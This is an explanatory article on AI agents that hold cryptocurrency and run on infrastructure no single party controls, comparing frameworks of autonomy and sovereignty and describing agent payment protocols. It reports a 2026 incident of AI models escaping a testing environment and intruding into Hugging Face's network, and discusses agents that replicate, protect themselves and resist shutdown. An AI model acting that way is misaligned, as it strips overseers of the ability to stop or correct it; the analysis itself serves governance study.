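# AI agents that hold their own money and run on infrastructure no single party controls

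## Background: what keeps an AI agent running, and who can normally stop it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Most agents run on rented computers, spend money from a card that belongs to a person or a firm, and stop when the cardholder or one of the suppliers decides. Since about 2024 developers have also built agents of another kind. These hold cryptocurrency in wallets of their own, buy computing power on open markets, and in some cases run inside secure enclaves, areas of a processor that keep out even the machine's owner. Combined in the right way, such parts could produce a sovereign agent, meaning one that no single party can switch off. (Governments use "sovereign AI" for something unrelated, a country's own data centres and models.)

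The idea is older than language models. It starts from the fact that a program runs only as long as somebody supplies what it runs on.

### What an ordinary agent depends on

A shop owner might set up an AI agent to answer customers' email and reorder stock. The shop owner is the agent's principal, the person it acts for and who is accountable for it. The agent needs six things to keep running, and both the shop owner and other people can cut off each of them.

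| What the agent needs | What it is for | Who else can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Works out each next step | The company that serves the model |
| A harness | The software around the model: instructions, memory, tools, limits | The vendor, if the harness is a hosted product |
| A rented computer | Runs the harness day and night | The cloud provider |
| Stored memory | Keeps notes, files and passwords between tasks | The cloud provider or database company |
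| Accounts | Give access to email, suppliers and other websites | Each service, for its own account |
| A payment card | Pays for everything above | The bank that issued it, or the card network |

Very few companies control the models that agents use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy*, a page that compares companies' terms, let it suspend or end a customer's access for a breach, because the law requires it, or because OpenAI judges "in our sole discretion" that this is necessary to prevent harm. Harnesses are easier to keep, because anyone with a copy of a published one can run it somewhere else. The developers of seven of the 30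 agents had published theirs.

The customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is fairly typical of contracts for renting the computer an agent runs on. A customer needs a valid email address and form of payment, and must be legally able to enter into contracts, which a program cannot do. AWS may suspend an account immediately on giving notice if the customer has not paid, or if the use looks fraudulent, threatens security or could expose AWS to liability. It may close any account for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with a government request. After an ordinary closure, AWS keeps the stored data for 30 days, and customers who have paid what they owe can retrieve it. AWS does not promise this to customers it cuts off for cause, so an agent could lose its memory as well as its computer. The agreement also makes the account holder responsible for all activity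 under the account, authorised or not.

The payment card is last in the table, but the other services depend on it. If the bank blocks the card, the bills go unpaid and the other suppliers gain the right to stop service too.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put agents like the shop owner's on the lowest of four levels of independence, where a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. At that level, they write, "termination is trivial" because the sponsor can end the process or revoke the passwords. This seems right if the sponsor notices in time and knows which accounts to close. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

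### A five-dollar payment between two programs

An AI agent that pays in cryptocurrency doesn't need a card or the bank that issues it. For example, one program can pay another five dollars for some data even if neither has a bank account.

A's software generates a private key, which is a very large random number, and keeps it secret. It uses a standard calculation to turn the private key into a public key, then derives an address from the public key. The address works like an account number. A can give it to anyone because nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the private key. B has its own key pair and address.

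A's dollars are stablecoins, blockchain tokens whose issuer tries to keep each one worth a US dollar. To pay B, A's software writes a short message with an instruction to move five tokens from A's address to B's and the fee for doing so. It then uses the private key to compute a digital signature for that exact message. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, and changing "five" to "fifty" makes the check fail. The message and its signature together form a signed transaction, which A sends to the network.

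The network's computers maintain a blockchain, a shared record that they can add to but do not delete from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a public bulletin board. Computers called validators decide what goes on the board. They check A's signature, check that A has five tokens to spend, and agree on an order for all the waiting transactions. The order prevents A from spending the same tokens twice. If A has also signed them away to someone else, the validators honour whichever transaction comes first and reject the other. Validators earn the fees, and on many blockchains they also put up a deposit that they lose if they behave dishonestly. Once the transaction is final, B's software reads the record, finds the five tokens and sends the data.

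Or B keeps the money and sends nothing. A smart contract, a program that sits on the blockchain and that all the validators execute, can deal with this. A pays the five tokens into the contract. The contract's code releases them to B if B delivers a file that matches a fingerprint A specified beforehand, and returns them to A if a day passes without one. No person holds the money in the meantime, and the contract needs no private key, because its code alone determines where the tokens go. (A stablecoin is itself a smart contract, in essence a table of addresses and balances with rules for changing it.)

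Blockchain payments differ most from card payments when the amounts are small. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, puts the minimum card fee at 30 cents plus a percentage, and fees on the cheaper blockchain networks at fractions of a cent. Thirty cents is 6 per cent of a five-dollar sale, which a shop can absorb, but it is 300 times a payment of a tenth of a cent, Xu's example of the price of a single query to a model.

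In the example, nobody asked who A was. Such a system is called "permissionless", meaning that any person or program can use it without an account, an identity check or approval. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) extends the word to computing power, describing "permissionless compute" as something that even a smart contract could buy. The term describes only who can start using a system, not who can interfere later. For example, the company behind a stablecoin can usually freeze the tokens at a given address.

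Allen and colleagues point out that blockchain records are public by default, so a smart contract cannot keep a secret, and that every validator repeats every computation, which makes computing on a blockchain expensive. A language model is far too large to run that way. The agent's money can sit on a blockchain, but the agent and its private key have to be on an ordinary machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and take the money.

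### Programs that pay their own rent

Adam Back's *autonomous agents* (1998), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, proposed most of the scheme eleven years before Bitcoin but lacked a currency that a program could hold. Back imagined a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs would "fund their own distribution" and either send profits to their creators or spend them on spreading further. He also saw that a machine's owner might refuse to host such a program, because it could pay for its hosting while breaking into other computers.

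*StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) describes a file-hosting site with no owner, an example that later writers kept returning to. Users send the site bitcoin, and it deducts a charge for each day of storage and each byte of traffic. When it has saved enough, it rents a server from another company and installs a copy of itself there. Maxwell acknowledged that the program could not find new hosts on its own, for "lack of sufficiently powerful AI", so it would have to buy that knowledge from people. A bidder would supply the start-up money and a script for installing the program on a new host. The parent program would test the copy, send it customers gradually, take a share of its profits and shut it down if it failed to pay. Once the copy had proved itself, the parent would repay the bidder with interest, keep some of the money and give the copy control of itself.

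Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* explains that when a copy of an agent runs out of money, the hosting company deletes its account and the program with it. It also warns that a host might steal the wallet, and suggests security chips as a defence, an early version of the secure enclave. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer, applied the idea to driverless taxis that would own themselves, hire programmers to improve their code and go bankrupt if they earned too little. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, Hearn called this a thought experiment, and David Bailey of Aston Business School doubted it would work because fleets buy and build more cheaply, so they would out-compete cars that own only themselves. The same objection applies to a lone program that competes with a cloud company.

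In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Vitalik Buterin (2013), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asked what stops the owner of a machine from shutting down a program that runs only there, or rewriting it to send the owner all its money. Buterin proposed spreading the program over many machines. Cryptographers can split a key into 1,000 pieces so that any 501 of them together can sign a transaction, while 500 reveal nothing. But the number of computing steps grows with the cube of the number of machines, from about 1,000 for ten machines to a billion for a thousand. Buterin concluded that only the core of a program could run this way, and that outside contractors should do the harder thinking.

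The vocabulary dates from the following spring, when *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) defined an autonomous agent as one that needs no particular human to be involved, or even to know that it exists. Computer viruses already meet this definition. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, also makes its own decisions and holds its own capital, but it relies on hiring people for work it cannot do. Most of today's DAOs decide by the votes of token holders, and Buterin would have called them "decentralised organisations". An AI agent with a wallet is closer to his autonomous agent. Buterin also ranked such agents by versatility. The simplest self-copying cloud service could rent servers only from a fixed list of companies, while a better one could rent from any company, given a link to its website. More versatile agents could upgrade their own software, and still more versatile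 ones could discover and enter new industries.

*Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, 2016) describes an attempt by students at Delft University of Technology to build the simplest kind of such agent. Their program was meant to run exit nodes, the points where an anonymous file-sharing network meets the open internet, and to sell the credit it earned for bitcoin. The first prototype bought a server with bitcoin and installed itself there. None of the hosts that accepted bitcoin offered an interface for programs, so the students automated a web browser to fill in the order forms. Some hosts blocked their early attempts. One changed its website just before the trial of the second prototype, and the trial never properly took place. Another banned a test server within a day over copyright infringement, while a third let its server run at six times the agreed bandwidth.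 The program could buy servers for a while, but its ability to earn bitcoin was never tested. The market where it was supposed to sell its credit was not ready in time, and the only planned buyer was a second program that the project would fund. *PlebNet* (Heijligers, van den Berg and Hoppenbrouwer, 2017) describes a rebuilt version of the system, which it calls a "botnet for good".

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024), written in 2022 by a group in Japan, describes a smart contract that needs no hosting company because it runs entirely on a blockchain. The contract carries a "genome", a short string of data from which its code draws a branching, coloured figure, and it sells these pictures as digital collectibles for ether, Ethereum's currency. When it has collected enough ether, it creates a copy of itself with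 a slightly mutated genome, so contracts whose pictures sell well leave more offspring. The group stressed that it would have no more control over the contracts after release than anyone else.

An Ethereum contract cannot start a transaction; it sits idle until an outside account calls it. Masumori and colleagues got around this with a bounty. Anyone who calls the contract when it is due to reproduce gets back more ether than the call cost, and the contract's code still determines what happens. On a test network the population reached 225, which is good evidence that the copying worked but hardly any evidence about whether the contracts could earn money, since ether on a test network has no market price. The Delft program could act on its own initiative, but any host could delete it, which no single host can do to an Ethereum contract.

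### What language models changed

All these programs followed fixed rules. The Delft students wrote separate purchasing code for each host, and a redesigned order page could break it. A language model can read and fill in an unfamiliar order page, and can read it again after a redesign. Maxwell's file host had to pay people for this ability, which moves an agent above the lowest level of Buterin's scale.

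It also widens what an agent can sell. Maxwell's program hosted files and the Masumori contract drew pictures because their designers had chosen those tasks in advance. Qu and colleagues describe agents that browse the web, write and run code, and call on outside services, and users who have set them to trading and freelance jobs. Such an agent can look for work and switch to another kind when the first stops paying. It also doesn't need a person to start it each time. Staufer and colleagues found six products whose agents start in response to events, such as a new email or a database change, and then carry out the task with no human involvement.

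The new abilities made agents dependent on a new supplier. The Masumori contract contained all the logic it needed, and the Delft program more or less did too, but an agent built on GPT, Claude or Gemini has to buy every step of its reasoning from a company that can refuse the next request. An agent can avoid depending on that company by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but it then has to rent a much more powerful machine and depends on that machine's owner.

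## Automation, autonomy and sovereignty: three things often confused

A crypto wallet lets an AI agent hold and spend money without a bank, but the companies that supply the agent's computer and model can still cut it off. Companies that sell these wallets often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the common misconceptions of their field.

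The three are confused partly because AI researchers and blockchain developers mean different things by "autonomous". In AI, an autonomous system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules written in advance. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because outsiders can't easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, although it only follows fixed rules. Allen and colleagues call the first kind intelligence autonomy and the second execution autonomy. Today's AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but most lack execution autonomy because an administrator can turn off the server.

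A wallet adds automation. The agent's software can trade and pay without waiting for a person to approve each step, but it can also do this through a bank that offers an interface for programs. Allen and colleagues accept the narrower claim that a blockchain payment system is harder to censor than a bank's and can process an agent's payments like anyone else's. This protects the payments but doesn't keep the agent running.

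AI researchers usually grade autonomy on a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), point out that the field has no standard way to measure it, and adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their scale, a Level 1 system can do a single automated task, a Level 2 system can do a range of them, and a Level 5 system can do all tasks "without oversight or control". The top level combines what a system can do with whether anybody controls it, even though a very capable agent may work under close supervision and a simple program may be beyond anyone's control. The scale is meant to help people decide how much oversight an agent needs, but it doesn't measure whether an overseer could still stop it.

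### Sovereignty that comes from the infrastructure

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can step in when a system must be stopped or changed. They call the ability to do so override power. A cloud company has it over the machines it rents out, and a regulator has it indirectly, by giving orders to the company. They define sovereignty narrowly as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". Because this definition excludes only unilateral power, several parties acting together may still be able to stop a sovereign system.

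An agent has "agentic sovereignty" when it can persist, act and control resources, and the infrastructure it runs on makes it hard to override. Whether an agent is sovereign therefore depends partly on where it runs. On an ordinary cloud, it is autonomous but not sovereign. If its owner moves it, without changing the model, into an enclave on a decentralised compute market (a network of independently owned machines for rent), Hu and Rong count it as partly sovereign.

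National "sovereign AI" is close to the opposite of sovereignty for an AI agent. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) defines it as the ability of a region, operator or nation to keep operational control over AI systems. A government that pursues it wants to be able to shut those systems down itself.

Hu and Rong treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, which they call infrastructural hardness: how well the underlying systems resist collapse or interference by one party. Six properties contribute to it:

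- how many machines run the computation, and how widely they are spread
- whether the agent alone controls its keys, passwords and assets
- whether changing the system's settings takes the agreement of many parties
- whether the agent has the resources to carry on without any particular provider
- whether anybody can alter the code after release
- how far earlier choices restrict later changes

They don't say how to measure these properties or how to weigh one against another. Adding them up would be misleading. Hu and Rong describe the agent as the top of six layers, above physical cables, internet protocols, a blockchain, a compute market and an enclave, and they acknowledge that a failure at any layer can bring it down. If so, the agent is only as resilient as its weakest layer. An agent that runs on a single machine stops when someone switches that machine off, even if its blockchain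 has thousands of validators.

Hardness is uneven across their examples. They rate Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, as close to the maximum, because the agents' keys sit in enclaves that even the developers can't reach. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on the social network X, held valuable cryptocurrency, but X could have suspended its account at any time. Freysa was an agent that guarded a pot of prize money while people tried to talk it into paying out. Nobody could overrule its decisions except by persuading it, but this independence covered only the prize money.

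### Four levels, and what ends an agent at each

Qu and colleagues pay less attention to the platform and more to what the agent can do for itself. Their "self-sovereign agent" is a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep going, and that plans and acts online without ongoing human involvement. It must have four properties:

- operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person supervising in real time
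- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing to sustain itself without a fixed sponsor
- persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change

An agent gains these properties over four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What ends it |
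|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor stops the process or revokes its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine or account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new machines and moves its keys, memory and rules to them | Others remove copies faster than it makes them, or its way of earning stops working |
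| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises and tests its own strategies, tools and code | No single party; perhaps a joint effort, or a lasting loss of income |

The last entry is an inference, since Qu and colleagues don't name a specific way to end a Level 4 agent. Such an agent would still have to pay for computing, so it could run out of money. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet.

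The levels describe a plausible path, but an agent need not reach them in order. The Delft students' program from 2016 could buy a server and install itself there, which is most of what Level 3 requires, before anyone had shown that it could earn enough to support itself.

Qu and colleagues and Hu and Rong can also reach different verdicts on the same system. An agent that moves between ordinary cloud companies could reach Qu and colleagues' Level 3 without any enclave or blockchain program, even though each company has full power over the copy on its own machines. An agent on very hard infrastructure could live off donated money and never earn any. Hu and Rong would call it sovereign, but it would fall short of Qu and colleagues' Level 2. The two frameworks also disagree about a real system, Spore.fun. Qu and colleagues class it as only partially self-sovereign because agents of this kind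 mostly depend on one source of income, the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in a platform's policies could end that income.

### Unstoppable agents and rogue agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an autonomous agent that cannot be shut down. Such an agent may have a wallet but doesn't need one, whereas Qu and colleagues include money in their definition. Somebody might release an unstoppable agent on purpose, even maliciously, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its sandbox and copy itself. "Unstoppable" is probably too strong. Allen and colleagues themselves ask what could reliably detect and shut down such agents where no single party can intervene, a description much closer to Hu and Rong's definition.

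An agent can also escape its makers' control without becoming hard to stop. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous agent inside its systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the agent drove the intrusion from start to finish, and Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI defences to detect it. The intruders were OpenAI models that had exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's network, all without any human's knowledge or approval.

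In *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball uses this incident to distinguish rogue agents from sovereign ones. The agents were rogue, but they didn't copy themselves or try to obtain other machines, and their weights (the numbers that make up a model) never left OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, someone could have found the right computers and unplugged them. In Ball's view, a truly sovereign agent pays its own bills, and its weights aren't in any single place where someone could unplug it.

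Ball uses "rogue" in two ways. The OpenAI agents were rogue because they acted without permission. Among sovereign agents, Ball uses the word for those that people will want to crack down on, chiefly for crime. This change of meaning is hard to avoid because a sovereign agent may not need anyone's permission. Every such agent would be rogue in the first sense, and Ball wants to leave room for law-abiding ones.

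### Five hard cases

Hu and Rong discuss two opposite cases. A capable agent on a cloud server is highly autonomous but not sovereign at all, whether or not it has a wallet. A smart contract that nobody can alter has hardly any autonomy, but it is highly sovereign because its author can't change or stop it unless the code allows that. Hu and Fangting (2026) recall in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that halting a single contract called The DAO in 2016 took a contested "hard fork" of Ethereum, in which the people running the network's computers had to adopt new rules. So people can stop even an unalterable contract, but only if a great many of them agree.

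An agent can also hold its money securely and still depend on one company to function. Suppose it keeps its private key in an enclave but sends every question to that company's model. The company can't take the agent's money, but if the company refuses to answer, the agent can't decide how to spend it. This agent is clearly not sovereign by Ball's test, because the model's weights are on the company's computers. The verdict would be less clear if the agent could switch to another model, since one company's refusal would then only interrupt it.

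Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" once it has lost its principal, which can happen when the owner dies or loses the keys, or when the organisation in charge gradually breaks up. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change, and the agent keeps trading. They argue that if such an agent runs out of money it only freezes, and that anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later. This holds for a program stored on a blockchain, but an agent whose only memory is on a rented server will lose it when the host wipes the disk.

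A feral agent isn't necessarily a sovereign one. If the owner's key still works and can stop the agent, an heir who finds it in a drawer has override power. If the key is gone for good, that power is gone too, though not a line of the software has changed. Hu and Fangting are looser about this than Hu and Rong, despite having an author in common: their sovereign agents can have a living principal who holds "owner keys" and sets the agent's objective. It can also be hard to tell from outside whether an owner exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that people may deliberately hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. (A missing owner leaves an accountability gap, with nobody to answer for harm, while an owner who is present but locked out leaves an incapacitation gap.)

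A computer worm copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. Each machine's owner can delete the copy on it, but nobody can reach all the copies at once, so a worm survives much as a Level 3 agent does. Unlike the agent, it steals its computing instead of buying it. Qu and colleagues also point out that traditional malware is usually static and built for one purpose, whereas a self-sovereign agent could refine its tactics according to results. Hu and Rong's definition is awkward to apply to a worm because no single party can end it, yet it runs on machines whose owners could remove it but haven't, rather than on infrastructure designed to resist interference.

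The table applies each scheme to all five cases.

| Case | Allen and colleagues: autonomy | Hu and Rong: sovereign? | Qu and colleagues: level | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable cloud agent with a wallet | Intelligence, not execution | No | 1, or 2 if it covers its costs | Its owner, the cloud company or the model company, each alone |
| Fixed smart contract | Execution, not intelligence | Yes | None, as it cannot plan | Nobody alone; a large majority of the network together |
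| Enclave agent that relies on one company's model | Intelligence, little execution | Over its money only | 1, or 2 if it covers its costs | The model company alone, or the host by cutting the power |
| Self-funding agent with a dead owner and a working key | Intelligence; execution only if the key is lost | Not while somebody can use the key | 2, or 3 if it can change hosts | Whoever finds the key; also the host, if the agent cannot move |
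| Computer worm | Execution, not intelligence | Borderline | None, as it neither plans nor pays | Nobody alone; the owners of infected machines, one by one |

None of the five is an unstoppable autonomous agent. The contract and the worm lack intelligence autonomy, and each of the other three has at least one party that could stop it alone. The schemes disagree most about the contract and the worm, because Qu and colleagues ask what a system can do for itself, while Hu and Rong mainly ask who can stop it. Hu and Rong's test is more useful to somebody who needs to shut a system down today, but Qu and colleagues' levels are a better guide to whether it will still be running in a year, since even an agent that nobody can stop may run out of money.

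Researchers also mean different things by "self-sovereign". Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep pursuing goals a developer gave them, such as steady income. Hu and Fangting reserve the word for an agent that has become its own principal, owns property and can name its heirs. An agent could fit the first description for years without fitting the second.

### Consciousness, legitimacy and intent

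These definitions don't require an agent to be conscious. Qu and colleagues assume that language models are not conscious and that they go on following instructions. Ball explains that an agent with a long-term objective might still protect itself, because keeping its money, computing power and copies would help it reach almost any goal. A fixed contract can be hard to stop without any such reasoning.

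The word "sovereign" also suggests a right to rule, which Hu and Rong explicitly set aside. They borrow the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, which is a right that others recognise, and control, which can rest on force or technical means alone. A sovereign agent has at most control, and mainly over its own survival. Hu and Rong call this "negative sovereignty", a slightly unfortunate choice because the political theorist Robert Jackson had already used the phrase for states that have international recognition but little power. The agent is in the opposite position, since it can keep itself running but nobody has to recognise its right to do so.

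Sovereignty doesn't imply bad intent either. The self-copying contracts that Masumori and colleagues designed were meant to sell pictures. The agents imagined in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* would carry out a dead person's wishes, such as tending an archive or giving to charity, and no relative or court could overrule them. But an agent created with good intentions can still behave badly later, and if nobody can correct it, it will keep following a mistaken instruction.

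## Holding and spending money without a bank account

### Why a bank needs a person and a blockchain does not

A bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer, so the customer must be a human or a legally recognised organisation, such as a company. A US bank must collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and must then monitor the account for signs of money laundering. Card companies often lend the money for a purchase and may reverse the purchase weeks later, so they need someone to bill. A program can operate a bank account, but the money and the debts belong to its owner.

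*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what a software agent needs before it can use regulated finance: account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, permissions, outsourcing reviews and an agreement on who is liable. A self-custody wallet requires none of this because nobody owes its holder anything, and the validators who check a payment's signature can't tell whether a person, a company or a script produced it.

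The identity checks return when somebody exchanges tokens for money in a bank, because financial regulation has mostly applied at that point, as Allen and colleagues explain. An agent that earns stablecoins and pays its suppliers in them may never need to make that exchange.

### Who can sign

How much control an agent has over "its own wallet" depends on who can produce a valid signature.

In the simplest arrangement, a company keeps the private key and signs transactions when the agent's software requests them. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, offers "Agentic Accounts" that work this way, so users never handle a private key. This is convenient, but it resembles a bank account because the company can decline to sign.

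Several parties can also split a key. Suppose the agent, its owner and a wallet company each hold one share, and any two shares are enough to sign a payment. Two of the parties each compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature without the whole key existing in one place. A thief who breaks into the agent's machine gets only one share, which can't sign a payment alone. But the agent can't pay without help, and the owner and the company could empty the wallet without the agent.

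If the agent alone holds the key, nobody has to approve its payments and nobody can correct them. The machine's owner could still copy the key unless it is stored in a secure enclave. A developer who generated the key could also copy it. Outsiders can attack such agents by feeding them false data, tricking them into unintended actions or extracting their keys, according to a January 2026 study cited in *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026). Wu adds that an agent's blockchain payments cannot be undone.

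A smart account is meant to limit that damage. It is a smart contract that holds the money and checks each request before paying. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary Ethereum account, by contrast, is controlled by a single key and cannot apply rules of its own. Under ERC-4337, a proposed Ethereum standard, the agent signs a request and a service called a bundler submits it, along with other people's requests, to a shared contract. That contract has each account check its own request, then carries out the valid ones. Creating a basic smart account uses 381,489 units of gas, the measure on which Ethereum bases its fees, or about 18 times as much as a simple transfer.

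EIP-7702, which Ethereum adopted in 2025, lets an ordinary account run a contract's code while keeping its address. But the original key still has full control of the account, so whoever holds it can replace the code or make payments that bypass the code's rules. A spending cap on such an account restrains an agent only if someone else holds the original key. Xia and colleagues also cite a security analysis that found attacks that are possible only when EIP-7702 and ERC-4337 are used together.

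The usual solution is a session key, a second key that the account accepts only within limits. An owner might keep the main key and give the agent one that can spend 20 dollars a day, at three suppliers' addresses, until the end of the month. Someone who stole the session key could waste 20 dollars a day at those suppliers until the owner noticed and cancelled it. If the owner destroyed the main key, nobody could raise or remove the agent's spending cap.

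Developers can also have software check the spending rules before the key signs a payment, instead of enforcing them on the blockchain. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that runs eight checks, covering the size of the payment, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether the recipient is new, the balance that would remain and the overall budget. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's phone for approval, and raising a limit requires a fingerprint or another biometric check. Wang aims to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones, but the paper includes only a test plan, not results. Wang also concedes that the protection fails if the agent can call the signing function directly. A smart account is safer in this respect because its contract applies the limits to every payment a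 session key signs, even if an attacker controls the machine.

| Arrangement | Who can pay | Who else controls the wallet | If someone tricks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds the key | The company, at the agent's request | The company | The company may catch the payment |
| Three parties split the key and any two can sign | The agent with one other party | The owner and the company together | A second party has to agree first |
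| The agent alone holds the key | The agent | Nobody, unless someone has copied the key | It can lose everything |
| A smart account with a session key | The agent, within the limits | Whoever holds the main key | It can lose up to the limit |

### One payment from request to delivery

The web's designers reserved an error code, "402 Payment Required", in the 1990s for a payment system that never arrived. Coinbase's x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, uses that code. CoinGecko, for example, sells cryptocurrency market data through x402 at one cent per request. The steps below follow Coinbase's description, with figures from the sample payment in PayAI's copy of the specification.

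1. The agent's software requests the data from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" with its terms, which are 10,000 units of USDC, the address to pay and a 60-second time limit. USDC is a stablecoin from the company Circle, and a dollar contains a million of its units, so the price is one cent.
3. The agent's software writes an authorisation that names both addresses and the amount, a 65-second period in which it is valid, and a random number that works only once. It signs this and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
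4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance, the amount, the timing and the match with the seller's terms, and then simulates the transfer.
5. If everything is in order, the server does the work, such as looking up the price of a token.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The USDC contract moves one cent from the agent's address to the seller's.
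7. The server delivers the data with a receipt.

The facilitator can't redirect the payment or change the amount without invalidating the signature. Since the facilitator pays the network fee, the agent doesn't need any ether. But the agent pays before it sees the data, and x402 doesn't check whether the data is any good. That hardly matters for a one-cent payment, but it would for a large order.

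Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month, or 10 per cent of a one-cent sale. The fee would take all of a tenth-of-a-cent sale, so Coinbase also lets sellers collect signed vouchers and claim thousands of them in one blockchain transaction. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) describes a second version that lets buyers who prove they control the same wallet return to something they have paid for. This version also allows facilitators that use bank transfers or cards, so an x402 payment needn't involve a blockchain.

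### Schemes that keep a person's mandate

An x402 payment shows the seller that the holder of a key agreed to pay, but not whether a person wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record what the person authorised. According to Splunk's *The Agent Economy: When AIs Pay Each Other*, each purchase produces three signed "mandates". If someone sends an agent to buy running shoes for under 120 dollars, the Intent Mandate records the request and the spending limit, the Cart Mandate records the exact pair, price and seller, and the Payment Mandate records the charge and the payment method. The user approves the cart if present; otherwise, the agent relies on the Intent Mandate, in which the user has already authorised it to buy within limits. The blockchain security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known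 for login standards, in April 2026.

The card networks have built their own schemes, including Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. These let an agent start purchases on an existing card account, so the cardholder remains the customer. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* argues that cards suit purchases for a person, such as a flight, while stablecoins suit tiny payments between programs. Visa has a stake in both because it contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment companies Stripe and Tempo developed as a rival to x402. Visa admits that nobody has settled who is responsible when a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending. Resolving a card dispute also depends on identifying one clear order, which may not be possible when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

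The difference matters most for an agent with no owner. It could keep paying through x402 as long as it had money and a key. Under AP2 it could at most use up an old Intent Mandate, since nobody would sign a new one. However, the two kinds of scheme are converging, and Visa notes that several card-based protocols are adding support for stablecoins.

### How much agents actually buy

Promoters of agent payments usually quote the number of transactions. Reppel and colleagues reported more than 100 million x402 payments by December 2025. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million on Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase runs, by the end of September 2026.

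These counts are very weak evidence of demand, because anyone can create wallets and pay themselves while a facilitator covers the fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, and estimated that reproducing the entire count would cost about 356,000 dollars in network fees, which the facilitators would pay. The study traced where each wallet's money came from, grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds, and checked whether payments left the group. It found that 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed inside a group of linked wallets, and only 15 per cent went to anyone else.

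Two cases account for much of the total. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. An operator called lnpay spread money over 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own address. About 98 per cent of the $416,000 that address received went straight back to the wallet that had supplied the money.

Ling and colleagues examined 44.1 million dollars in payments, of which 20.3 million was not provably fictitious. Only 188,000 dollars demonstrably reached an independent service in Coinbase's public catalogue. These are loose limits on the genuine total, because some payments inside a group may come from a wallet company's real customers, and some services that never joined the catalogue may be genuine. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base lead to just 811 recipient addresses, and only 249 of those had ever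 earned at least ten dollars.

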